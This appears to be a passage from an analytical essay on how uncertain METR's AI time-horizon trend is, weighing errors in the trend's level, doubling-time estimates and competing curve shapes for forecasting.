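The height of the line is the least certain part of the trend. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower all the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise them by 28 to 47%.

Time horizons can differ greatly between kinds of work. Kwa reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures for real work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. METR's error bars could be valid for its own kind of task and still exclude both companies' figures.

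An error in the level has a limited effect on forecasts if growth is exponential. An error of a factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so if horizons double every 131 days, it shifts the date at which they reach any given length by about five months.

### The slope

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. Kwa's main defence of the plot rests on this. The horizons span several orders of magnitude, so the slope can be fairly precise even if no single horizon is.

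A moderate bias at the top of the range has little effect on the estimated doubling time. GPT-4o's horizon was about 5 minutes on the larger suite and Opus 4.6's was 12 hours, a difference of 7.2 doublings. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 7 h 38 min, the difference would be 6.5 doublings, and the doubling time between the two models would be 10% longer. In all of ErnestScribbler's variations, the overall doubling time changed by less than 10%.

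The errors don't always cancel, though, because estimates for models with very different horizons depend on different tasks. When METR enlarged the suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The line became steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new estimate has a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. Over that range, a horizon would take between 13 and 20 months to grow from 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours.

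Some timing errors could also change the slope of the trend line. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that METR might misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025 if it had systematically misestimated how long people take on the long tasks it had no human times for. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data to check.

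The slope also depends on how the horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the task length up to which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. An error bar on either doubling time would not cover the choice of definition.

### The shape

Moss fitted four kinds of trend to METR's data: one exponential, two that grow faster and one that levels off. The four trends fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly.

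METR replies that its 2025 paper did compare curve shapes, and that an exponential fitted much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It rejects a levelling-off curve because it sees no sign of a slowdown, and because the ceiling is very hard to estimate from the early part of such a curve. METR and Moss can both be right, since data that rule out a hyperbola may still allow a gentle upward bend, and Moss's case rests partly on the same lack of information about a ceiling.

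A rough calculation shows how much such a bend could change a forecast. Suppose 12 models appear at even intervals over three years, and their horizons scatter independently around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling. A curve with just enough bend to reach the edge of the 95% interval for curvature stays within a factor of 1.5 of the best-fitting straight line throughout the data. Two years after the data end, the curve and the line differ by a factor of about 27. Kwa makes a similar point about a well-known forecasting model, in which changing the assumed rate of acceleration can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

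The trend could also have a single bend. *METR Time Horizons* argues that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. METR's own intervals give this mixed support. On the original suite, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 129 to 211 days, which includes the long-run figure of 196 days. On the larger suite, it was 107 to 161 days, which excludes that figure. Choosing the date of a bend by looking at the plot also requires a larger critical value.

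Evidence for a later acceleration comes from a different measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's assessment that capabilities at Anthropic, measured by this index, are now advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That interval excludes a constant rate, but one company's progress could speed up without METR's trend for all leading models becoming steeper.

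Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months for November 2026, or tenfold growth a year, the same rate that *METR Time Horizons* gave for the period after 2024. Taken at face value, this fits a single speed-up followed by steady exponential growth better than it fits continuous acceleration. However, METR had changed its tasks again by then, and the previous change shortened the doubling time by a fifth.
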